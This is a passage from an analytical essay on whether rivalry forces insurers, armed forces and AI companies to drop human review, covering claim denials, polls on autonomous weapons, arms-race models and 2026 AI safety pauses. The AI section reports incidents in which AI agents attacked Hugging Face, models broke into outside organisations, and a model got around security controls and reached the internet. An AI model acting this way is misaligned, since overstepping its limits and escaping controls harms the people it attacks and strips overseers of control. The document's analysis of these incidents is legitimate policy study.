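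In practice, we can infer little about b from an insurer's position on such a bill. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS had told the subcommittee in 2023, before California's legislature took up the bill, that people made their final denials. If that is true of an insurer, it loses nothing by supporting the law and may gain good publicity. Large insurers have also signed a federal pledge on prior authorization, and CMS lists among its goals that medical professionals review all clinical denials. An insurer gives up little by signing if it believes, or at least claims, that it already does this.

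The law's cost to an insurer that signs denials in bulk depends on enforcement. If doctors cost $150 an hour, having them sign 300,000 denials costs $15,000 at 1.2 seconds each and $7.5 million at ten minutes each. The insurer might support the bill if it expected regulators to accept a quick signature, and oppose it if it expected them to demand a real review. It might also object to a broad definition of AI that covered simple rules in its billing software. A large insurer with plenty of doctors might support a strict law because smaller competitors would struggle to comply. Trade associations, which do much of the lobbying, have to find a position all these members can accept.

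Insurers' conduct under earlier laws is better evidence. State laws requiring a doctor's review already bound Cigna's competitors too, so an insurer compelled by its rivals had the common rule it should have wanted. Cigna looked for a way around it. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. We would expect this from a firm with a positive b. But a firm with a negative b might do the same if it believed that competitors were already evading the rule, and Muney knew that UnitedHealthcare had built a similar system. Such a firm would have reason to ask regulators to enforce the rule against everyone.

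Insurers may be more honest in their forecasts to investors than in their lobbying, because misleading investors can be expensive. In 2024, CMS began limiting the grounds on which all Medicare Advantage insurers could deny care. Some insurers said the rules could reduce their growth and profits, according to the Senate subcommittee, and Humana's finance chief expected the company to approve more hospital stays. If competition had been forcing insurers to deny more care than they wanted to, a limit on all of them should have raised their profits. Their forecasts suggest that they benefited from denials even when their competitors also denied care, although these rules concern the reasons for a denial and not whether a person makes it.

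## Support for autonomous weapons when a rival state builds them

A state that falls behind its rivals can lose territory or a war, so L, the loss from keeping human review after a rival has removed it, should be larger for armed forces than for an insurer. Voluntary preference is also harder to define for armed forces, because a state with no rivals would hardly need weapons. The joint-outcome question still applies, since a state acts under compulsion if it removes human approval of attacks but would prefer that both sides kept it.

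An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, but an army can buy one and still require an officer to approve every attack. Most of the surveys below measure public support for building such weapons, not for removing the officer's approval.

### How support changes when others build first

Researchers can test how rivals affect public opinion by randomly varying what people hear about other countries, much as the two central banks did with firms. In 2016, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an early experiment in *Research & Politics* on how context affects opinion of autonomous weapons. Some participants gave their opinion without any background. Others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were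 not.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a reply to a critic, Horowitz (2016) explains that support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. He later said in a lecture that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to the Colgate Maroon-News article *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

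Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, notes in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that 48% of the participants who read no scenario opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. She objects that Horowitz's scenarios gave only reasons to favour the weapons and never mentioned civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz answers that he wanted to find out whether opposition would survive favourable arguments. Her objection also applies to questions about rivals. A balanced experiment would tell some participants that a rival had built the weapons and others that it had given them up.

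In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported the United States developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. The split was almost the same among Horowitz's respondents who were given no scenario. When Gallup asked people to consider other countries developing the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Nearly all of the increase was in strong support, which rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

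Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, in which case this was not an experiment. People who have just opposed the weapons can guess, when they are then asked about other countries, that they are expected to change their answer. They could also have imagined a rival when answering the first question. In the same poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, so many of the 39% may already have had China in mind. We therefore can't treat 39% as the share who would want the weapons if no other country were building them.

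The closest test of a rival's influence is *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey experiment with 2,500 people in the United States. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents were told that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon.

The effect of news about allies makes that conclusion less certain. An ally's weapons don't threaten the United States, so people who respond to this news may have learned that the weapons work, or may find them more acceptable because friendly democracies are building them. But they may also infer that the allies know of a serious threat, in which case fear would still explain the response.

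### Whether people would rather that nobody had them

DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. If news about rivals had convinced people that autonomous weapons were good in themselves, support for limits should have fallen. Being willing to build the weapons because others do, while still wanting everyone to stop, fits the definition of compulsion. This evidence is only suggestive, because a survey of this size could miss a small drop in support and "cooperation" can mean much less than giving the weapons up.

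A University of Maryland poll came closer to asking what people want rival states to do jointly. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the university's Program for Public Consultation, reports that 74% of 1,202 American adults wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency. Before answering, they read arguments on both sides, including that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway. The arguments against the treaty convinced 60% to 64% of respondents, and those in favour convinced 74% to 81%.

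Together, the two American polls imply that some people would build autonomous weapons if other countries did so first, and also want a ban for everyone. If 53% hold the first view and 74% hold the second, the share who hold both is at least 53 + 74 − 100 = 27% and could be as high as 53%. The same calculation with Gallup's first question, which did not mention a rival, shows that at least 13% would support building the weapons and also want a ban. They may be assuming that rivals are already building them.

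These figures are rough because the two polls used different samples and wording. The Maryland respondents also favoured almost everything they were asked about, with 74% to 80% supporting the survey's other AI rules, such as those on testing, audits and fake videos. The treaty was no more popular than a rule about labelling videos. Some people probably approve of any rule that sounds responsible. Support for the treaty had also fallen from 81% in 2024.

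### Building the weapon and removing the approval

Americans seem much more willing to develop autonomous weapons as a defense against rivals than to remove human approval for using them. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults for the think tank ITIF, found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them but not deploy them. Yet 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. The poll didn't test whether respondents would change their minds if a rival had already stopped requiring human approval.

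Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and Finland, to rate six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The six uses differed in more than the amount of human control, so the survey can't show exactly how much support falls when a person no longer approves the attack.

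The survey also suggests that rivalry explains less than general enthusiasm for AI. Rating AI's benefits to society one point higher was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, trusting Russia one point less was associated with only 0.04 or 0.05 points more support. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan. But trust is only a loose measure of fear of a military rival, because someone can distrust Russia without knowing anything about its weapons.

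People who saw AI as riskier supported its military use slightly more, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is dangerous also think their country can't go without it if adversaries have it, which would be a form of compulsion. Another is that some people consider AI important in every respect, good and bad. The survey can't distinguish between the two.

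*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative American sample that varied the amount of human control but not what a rival was doing. Greater machine autonomy had little effect on whether people thought a system was reliable, but it reduced the blame they placed on a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. If commanders and courts react the same way, an operator has a personal reason to let the machine decide, which would raise his b even if no rival had removed human approval.

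In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was not significantly different when the opponent was an aggressive state rather than a terrorist group, although it was higher in China than elsewhere. The experiment did not vary whether the opponent had autonomous weapons itself. The researchers in these studies varied human control or the type of enemy, but none of them told people that a rival had stopped requiring human approval and then asked whether their own country should do the same.

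### Why defence ministries may decide differently

Public opinion is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would do. Horowitz points out that most people know little about foreign policy, so their answers may be "non-attitudes", opinions they form on the spot when a pollster asks. Officials know more about what the weapons can do and what rivals have, and they have to pay for any weapons they buy out of a limited budget.

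*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013), which reports an earlier American poll, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. A general poll includes few serving soldiers, and those it includes don't decide what the Pentagon buys. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that officers favor the weapons more than everyone else does.

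Elections give ministers a reason to care about public opinion, but ministers also influence it. Axios notes that American defence officials present AI as a competition in which falling behind China would put the country at risk. If voters accept a weapon more readily when a rival has it, a ministry that wants the weapon for its own reasons benefits from talking about the rival. In that case, a government's claim that it had no choice is no better evidence of compulsion than the same claim from an executive.

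A study of decision-makers would have to recruit officers and procurement officials from several countries and ask them about one specific decision. Shooting down an incoming missile leaves seconds for approval, while attacking a building may leave hours. The researchers could then assign each participant at random to one of three versions of the same scenario:

1. The rival has no autonomous weapon.
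2. The rival has one, but an officer must approve each attack.
3. The rival has one and lets it attack without approval.

To rule out the learning channel, every version should give the same error rate and reaction time for the participant's own weapon. Participants would then decide whether their own forces should require approval. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the rival having the weapon, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the rival removing approval. Finally, the researchers would ask whether participants would rather both sides kept approval or both removed it, assuming each side could be sure the other complied.

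A survey of senior officers would need about 200 people for each version of the questionnaire, or 600 in all, to detect a change as large as the one in the Gallup poll, from 39% to 53%. That is a lot of officers to recruit, and they might repeat official policy instead of giving their own view. A war game in which they had to choose whether to leave human approval switched on could be more revealing.

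### Richardson's arms-race equation

Researchers can also study how states have reacted to one another's weapons in the past. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described an arms race with one equation for each state. If x is a state's level of arms and y is its rival's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left side is how fast the state's arms increase. On the right, k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g is its drive to arm regardless of what the rival has.

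Suppose two identical states have a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 2. If they ignored each other, k would be 0 and each would stop arming at a level of 2, where 2 − x = 0. If they react to each other, each state still adds arms when both are at 2, at a rate of 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 2 = 1 unit a year. The rate falls to 0.5 when both reach 3 and to zero when both reach 4. In general, each state settles at g/(a − k) with rivalry and at g/a without it, so rivalry accounts for a share k/a of the final level, which is half in this example. If k is at least as large as a, and g is positive, both states keep arming without limit.

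The difficulty is that very different values of k and g can lead to the same level of arms. In each row of the table, a is 1.

| Reaction to the rival (k) | Own drive (g) | Level each state reaches | Level without reaction | Share due to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Half |
| 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Three quarters |

This is the reflection problem again, with states in place of firms.

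Economists have tried to estimate k for many pairs of states, with limited success. Even for the United States and the Soviet Union, the results depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the equation. Studies of Greece and Turkey have found no clear evidence of an arms race. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which several studies agree that there was an arms race, but a 1994 analysis by Oren that accounted for the hostility between the two countries found none.

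Dunne and Smith (2007) review these methods in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and conclude that data on many countries can help estimate how strongly states react on average, but that two countries can't be studied in isolation from the wider strategic situation. For example, suppose that two states ignore each other, with k = 0 and a = 1, and that a threat from a common enemy raises g from 2 to 3 in both. Each increases its arms from 2 to 3. A researcher who assumed that g was still 2 would calculate k as 1/3 and attribute a third of each state's arms to a rivalry that doesn't exist.

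Domestic budgets can make states appear to react to each other when they don't, or hide a reaction that did happen. If two neighbours each spend a fixed share of national income on defence and their economies grow together, their military spending will rise together even if neither reacts to the other. If a parliament caps the defence budget, a ministry may answer its rival's new drones by buying drones instead of tanks. Its total spending stays the same, so k appears to be zero even though the ministry responded to its rival.

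Expectations are a further problem. A state that expects its rival to rearm next year may start this year, so its reaction comes before the rearmament it responds to. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) examines this issue and also considers whether the relationship between two states is stable over time. It may not be, since a change of government or a peace settlement can alter k partway through the data.

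As with firms' reaction slopes, even a perfect estimate of k would not show whether states were forced to arm. The other term, g, may include old grievances against the same rival, so setting k to zero would not remove all the effects of rivalry.

The bigger problem is that spending data don't show whether weapons need human approval. Dunne and Smith warn that research has concentrated on races in quantity between similar states because these are easier to estimate, and that races in the type of weapon may matter more. An army that already owns autonomous drones can stop requiring approval by changing its orders or a software setting, while its budget and number of weapons stay the same.

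To estimate k for human approval, researchers would need to know how often armed forces require it for each type of weapon over many years. None of the surveys or spending studies described here contains that information, and governments have reasons to keep it secret. Knowing the formal rules would not be enough either, because they don't show how closely officers review targets. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time during its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Each target would count as reviewed under the rules if an officer approved it, even if she spent no longer on it than Cigna's doctors spent on a denial.

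## AI companies' claims that rivals force their pace

Governments keep most of their rules on human approval of attacks secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, have published the conditions under which a rival's behaviour would change their own safeguards. Their executives also complain publicly about competitive pressure. Most of the evidence concerns how fast the companies train and release AI models and what safeguards they use, of which human review is only one. The closest measure of delegation to AI is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads.

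### Conditions in the safety policies

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared.

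These safeguards include refusing dangerous requests, restricting who can use a model, and having people and software monitor what it does. OpenAI could therefore use the clause without removing any human review.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If ChatGPT refuses to help a terrorist, for example, he can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI doesn't cite the customers it might lose. But safeguards also cost money and annoy customers, so a company that had never wanted them could give the same reason for dropping them as soon as one rival released a model without them.

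The promise to stay more protective than that rival is also a weak constraint. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 even if every other company stayed at 9. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic's pledge to pause did not originally depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that pledge, citing "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections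 would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model:

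1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, and the appendix requires no delay in such a race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may be the usual situation.

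The second commitment resembles a strategy in the assurance game, since Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is. A company that preferred weak safeguards would have little reason to make that promise, unless it expected never to have to keep it. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because of what rivals might do. That counts as compulsion by the definition used here, but outsiders can't check a fear about the future. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions up to July 2026 and still contains the appendix on competitors.

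### The pauses of 2026

Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Before the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down alone without that help.

Axios described OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Reuters reported a cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic announced its summer pauses in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the Straits Times covered its later delays in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains what triggered OpenAI's September pause.

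| Company | What it held back | Length | Trigger | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until August 28 | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on September 3 |
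| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date when announced | A model got around security controls and reached the internet | Google announced Gemini 4 |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Google released more Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Google released more Gemini 4 models |
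| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Concern about misuse | Google released more Gemini 4 models |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, lists four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18. Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding ability. So at least one major competitor kept releasing models while Anthropic and OpenAI held theirs back.

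The commercial cost of pausing is hard to measure from outside. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. An August report put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. If those figures are roughly right, the pauses did not hurt sales at the time. But a pause in training mainly delays future products, so any loss would come later.

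Other costs are easier to identify but harder to estimate in dollars. Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave up on listing its shares in 2026, and that Altman called going public inappropriate while concern about safety was growing. A month earlier, though, the finance chief had told staff only that the company might list in 2027 or sooner, so the decision may not have delayed the listing.

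*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment (making a model do what people intend) and related projects. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", but *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Something else may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

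A delay can also suit a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In April, OpenAI sent investors a memo about Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model to selected partners. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, the memo cited an analyst who thought a shortage of computing power might have influenced the decision. OpenAI had an interest in that explanation because it was trying to convince investors that it had the advantage in computing power. OpenAI could also have had a commercial reason to shelve its own GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses would want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, so even a monopoly might have shelved it.

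### What a company shows by slowing down alone

These pauses show that a single company can slow down, but competition could still prevent a long slowdown, because how much a company loses by waiting depends on how long it waits.

Suppose a company loses 0.5 units of value for each week it delays, because customers and staff leave for competitors. It would lose 3 units in a six-week pause. If it values the safety work it can do in that time at 6 units, it will pause on its own. In a 26-week pause it would lose 13 units, so it would not pause that long alone even if the safety work were worth 12. If its competitors paused too, most of that loss would disappear and the company would gain from the pause. Such a company would pause briefly and ask for a common rule on anything longer, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

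The length of a delay matters particularly in AI. If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead, and a six-month delay puts it three months behind.

Most of the pauses also followed an incident, and an incident changes what a company gains by continuing, even if it has no rivals. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI risked lawsuits, new regulation and further attacks if it continued as before. Its b, the net benefit of continuing without better safeguards, had probably turned negative. If b was low enough to outweigh competitive pressure for two weeks, we can infer little from a pause of that length about how strong the pressure was.

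Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because, if Amodei's account is right, no incident prompted it. The delay also seems to go further than the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required, unless Anthropic thought it had a clear lead or that its competitors had better safety measures. But Anthropic had recently seen OpenAI's accident, and may have learned from it that its own b was lower than it had believed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged every AI company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

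Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the summer pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He also wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify. A competitor has little reason to slow down in return if it doesn't know when a pause will begin or end, or whether the company is really observing it.

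### Would they rather that everyone slowed down?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that they want shared limits, which nearly answers the question of which joint outcome they prefer. Their requests became more specific during the year.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding federal rules and argued that requiring AI developers to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Anthropic later said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed it. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A signatory could support developing these tools but oppose using them.

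On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Three days later, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

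Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, apparently because of competition. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some kinds of agreement between companies would need government support to be legal.

Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman replied that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google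 released its Gemini 4 models over the following weeks. This shows how little an endorsement restricts the company that gives it, though it doesn't prove that Hassabis was insincere, since no common limit existed.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying on September 15 that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he meant it, Meta does not feel forced to match its rivals' pace, since it can be careful without an agreement. But Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that others will find it hard to catch up. A company that is behind has reason to oppose a slowdown and the leaders have reason to support one, so all three companies' positions match their commercial interests.

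On September 29, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown signed it, so signing is weak evidence of what a company would prefer.

Altman's claims about pressure from rivals have varied in strength. In mid-September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By November he and Brockman were calling shared standards essential, because careful companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The two positions are consistent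 if OpenAI can act alone at first but not for long. They are also consistent with OpenAI wanting credit in September for acting alone and an excuse to stop later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published on November 30, proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. But it rejects stopping development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of its reasons is about rivals, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The other two, that AI has great benefits and that Amodei believes companies can build it safely, would hold even if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world.

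thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to clarify exactly this point by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Without an answer, we can conclude that Amodei says he'd prefer everyone to go more slowly, but not that competition is the only thing keeping him from stopping.

A rule for American companies would also leave competition with China in place. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exporting advanced chips, and he argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports that in September President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". By the end of that month, the two countries had agreed to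 set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel may build trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

### Excuses and costly commitments

A company can use the claim that rivals force it to take risks both to excuse itself and to argue for rules that it may want for other reasons.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think AI companies should regulate themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulation for companies with large legal teams lets established companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. OpenAI suggests basing common limits on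 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and publishes its own results as a first step. The same argument applies to this proposal, because a company that helps choose the measure may choose one that suits it.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes exempting companies that comply with a federal law from liability for harm. A company that only wanted favourable rules would normally ask for one national rule and protection from lawsuits. But large companies can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than small ones, so leaving states free to pass their own laws could still help Anthropic against a new competitor.

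The better reply to the accusation of self-interest is that companies have taken steps that cost them money. An insincere company can sign a letter for free, but it will hesitate to delay its next product. A delay is evidence of sincerity only if it costs the company more than it gains by looking responsible. Suppose a six-week delay costs $800 million in later sales. If looking responsible is worth $1 billion to the company, it should delay even if it doesn't care about safety. If looking responsible is worth only $300 million, it will delay only if it values the safety work, or a better chance of a common rule, at more than $500 million.

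The reputational gain from caution may be large. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that competitors then became more interested in copying it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that such practices sometimes attract customers too. To the extent that he is right, competition rewards caution, and G, the gain from dropping safeguards before a rival does, is smaller than it looks or even negative. A company can't easily claim both that safety attracts staff and customers and that competition forces it to give up safety, although both could be true at different levels of caution.

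Amodei's September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The share sale raised $81.3 billion on November 19, according to UA.News. If a more responsible image had raised the share price by 1%, it would have added about $800 million. Anthropic announced its November delay after the sale, so that announcement could not have increased the amount raised.

A commitment may also become less demanding after a company has made it, as the promise to admit evaluators shows. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes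 doesn't.

The most convincing commitments are those that outsiders can verify and that the company can't easily reverse. Of the measures taken in 2026, holding back a finished model probably comes closest to being verifiable, because everyone can see that it isn't on sale. All of the measures are easy to reverse. Anthropic can resume pretraining in January, and OpenAI can release a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra whenever it considers one ready. Insurers' lobbying for laws they may already obey is even weaker evidence.

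### How much AI research Claude leads

Slowing down AI development is different from keeping people in charge of it. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* explains that leading a task means carrying it out from start to finish on a simple human instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic said Claude never worked fully autonomously. The figure shows that people had handed over more of the work, but not that they had stopped reviewing it.

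Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering. If 1,000 employees supervised them, each would be responsible for 30 agents, and supervision could easily become a formality. Anthropic had a version of Claude rate how much of the work Claude had led, on an outside company's scale, and people then checked the results.

Anthropic said it published the figure because the public and governments should know how close AI is to improving itself. That doesn't explain why it let Claude lead more of the research. Rivalry is one possible reason, but Claude also became more capable during those six months. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company with no competitors would also want to develop its products that much faster, so its b would be positive unless it feared losing control of the research.

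Other companies report the same development. Amodei writes that AI has begun to improve itself across the industry, and Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, as saying in September that Google was seeing early signs of it. Because of the reflection problem, the similar timing doesn't show that the companies are copying one another.

The best evidence on whether rivals affect this kind of delegation is a waiting period that Anthropic introduced in November. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it in research to improve later models, except for safety work. The wait is a form of human review because it gives people time to study the model and stop its use, though they review the model as a whole rather than each decision it makes. Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

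Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and a 14-day wait is what one would expect if rivals were forcing Anthropic's pace. If a company trained a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle and a 90-day wait about half. Anthropic could lose a lead of a few months if it waited 90 days alone, but its position would hardly change if every competitor waited too.

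There are other explanations for the gap. Anthropic calls the 14 days experimental and may extend them. Asking for a longer wait puts no burden on Anthropic until Congress passes a law, and the company might hope for a compromise at 30 days. The short wait is also a small burden, because researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime. Still, this is the clearest case in which a company has taken a limited measure alone and said how much further it would go if its rivals had to do the same.

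Not everyone in the industry thinks competition forces people to hand control to AI. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents its author's personal views, describes a company whose AI systems do everything better than people. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel", and market competition then spreads this through the economy. The owners would have that incentive even without a competitor. Lotz also cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei has disputed that reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and Altman and Brockman say they strongly disagree with a gradual handover. An employee who welcomes the handover has a reason to let Claude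 lead more of the research even if no other company is doing the same.

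## What each answer means for agreements to keep human review

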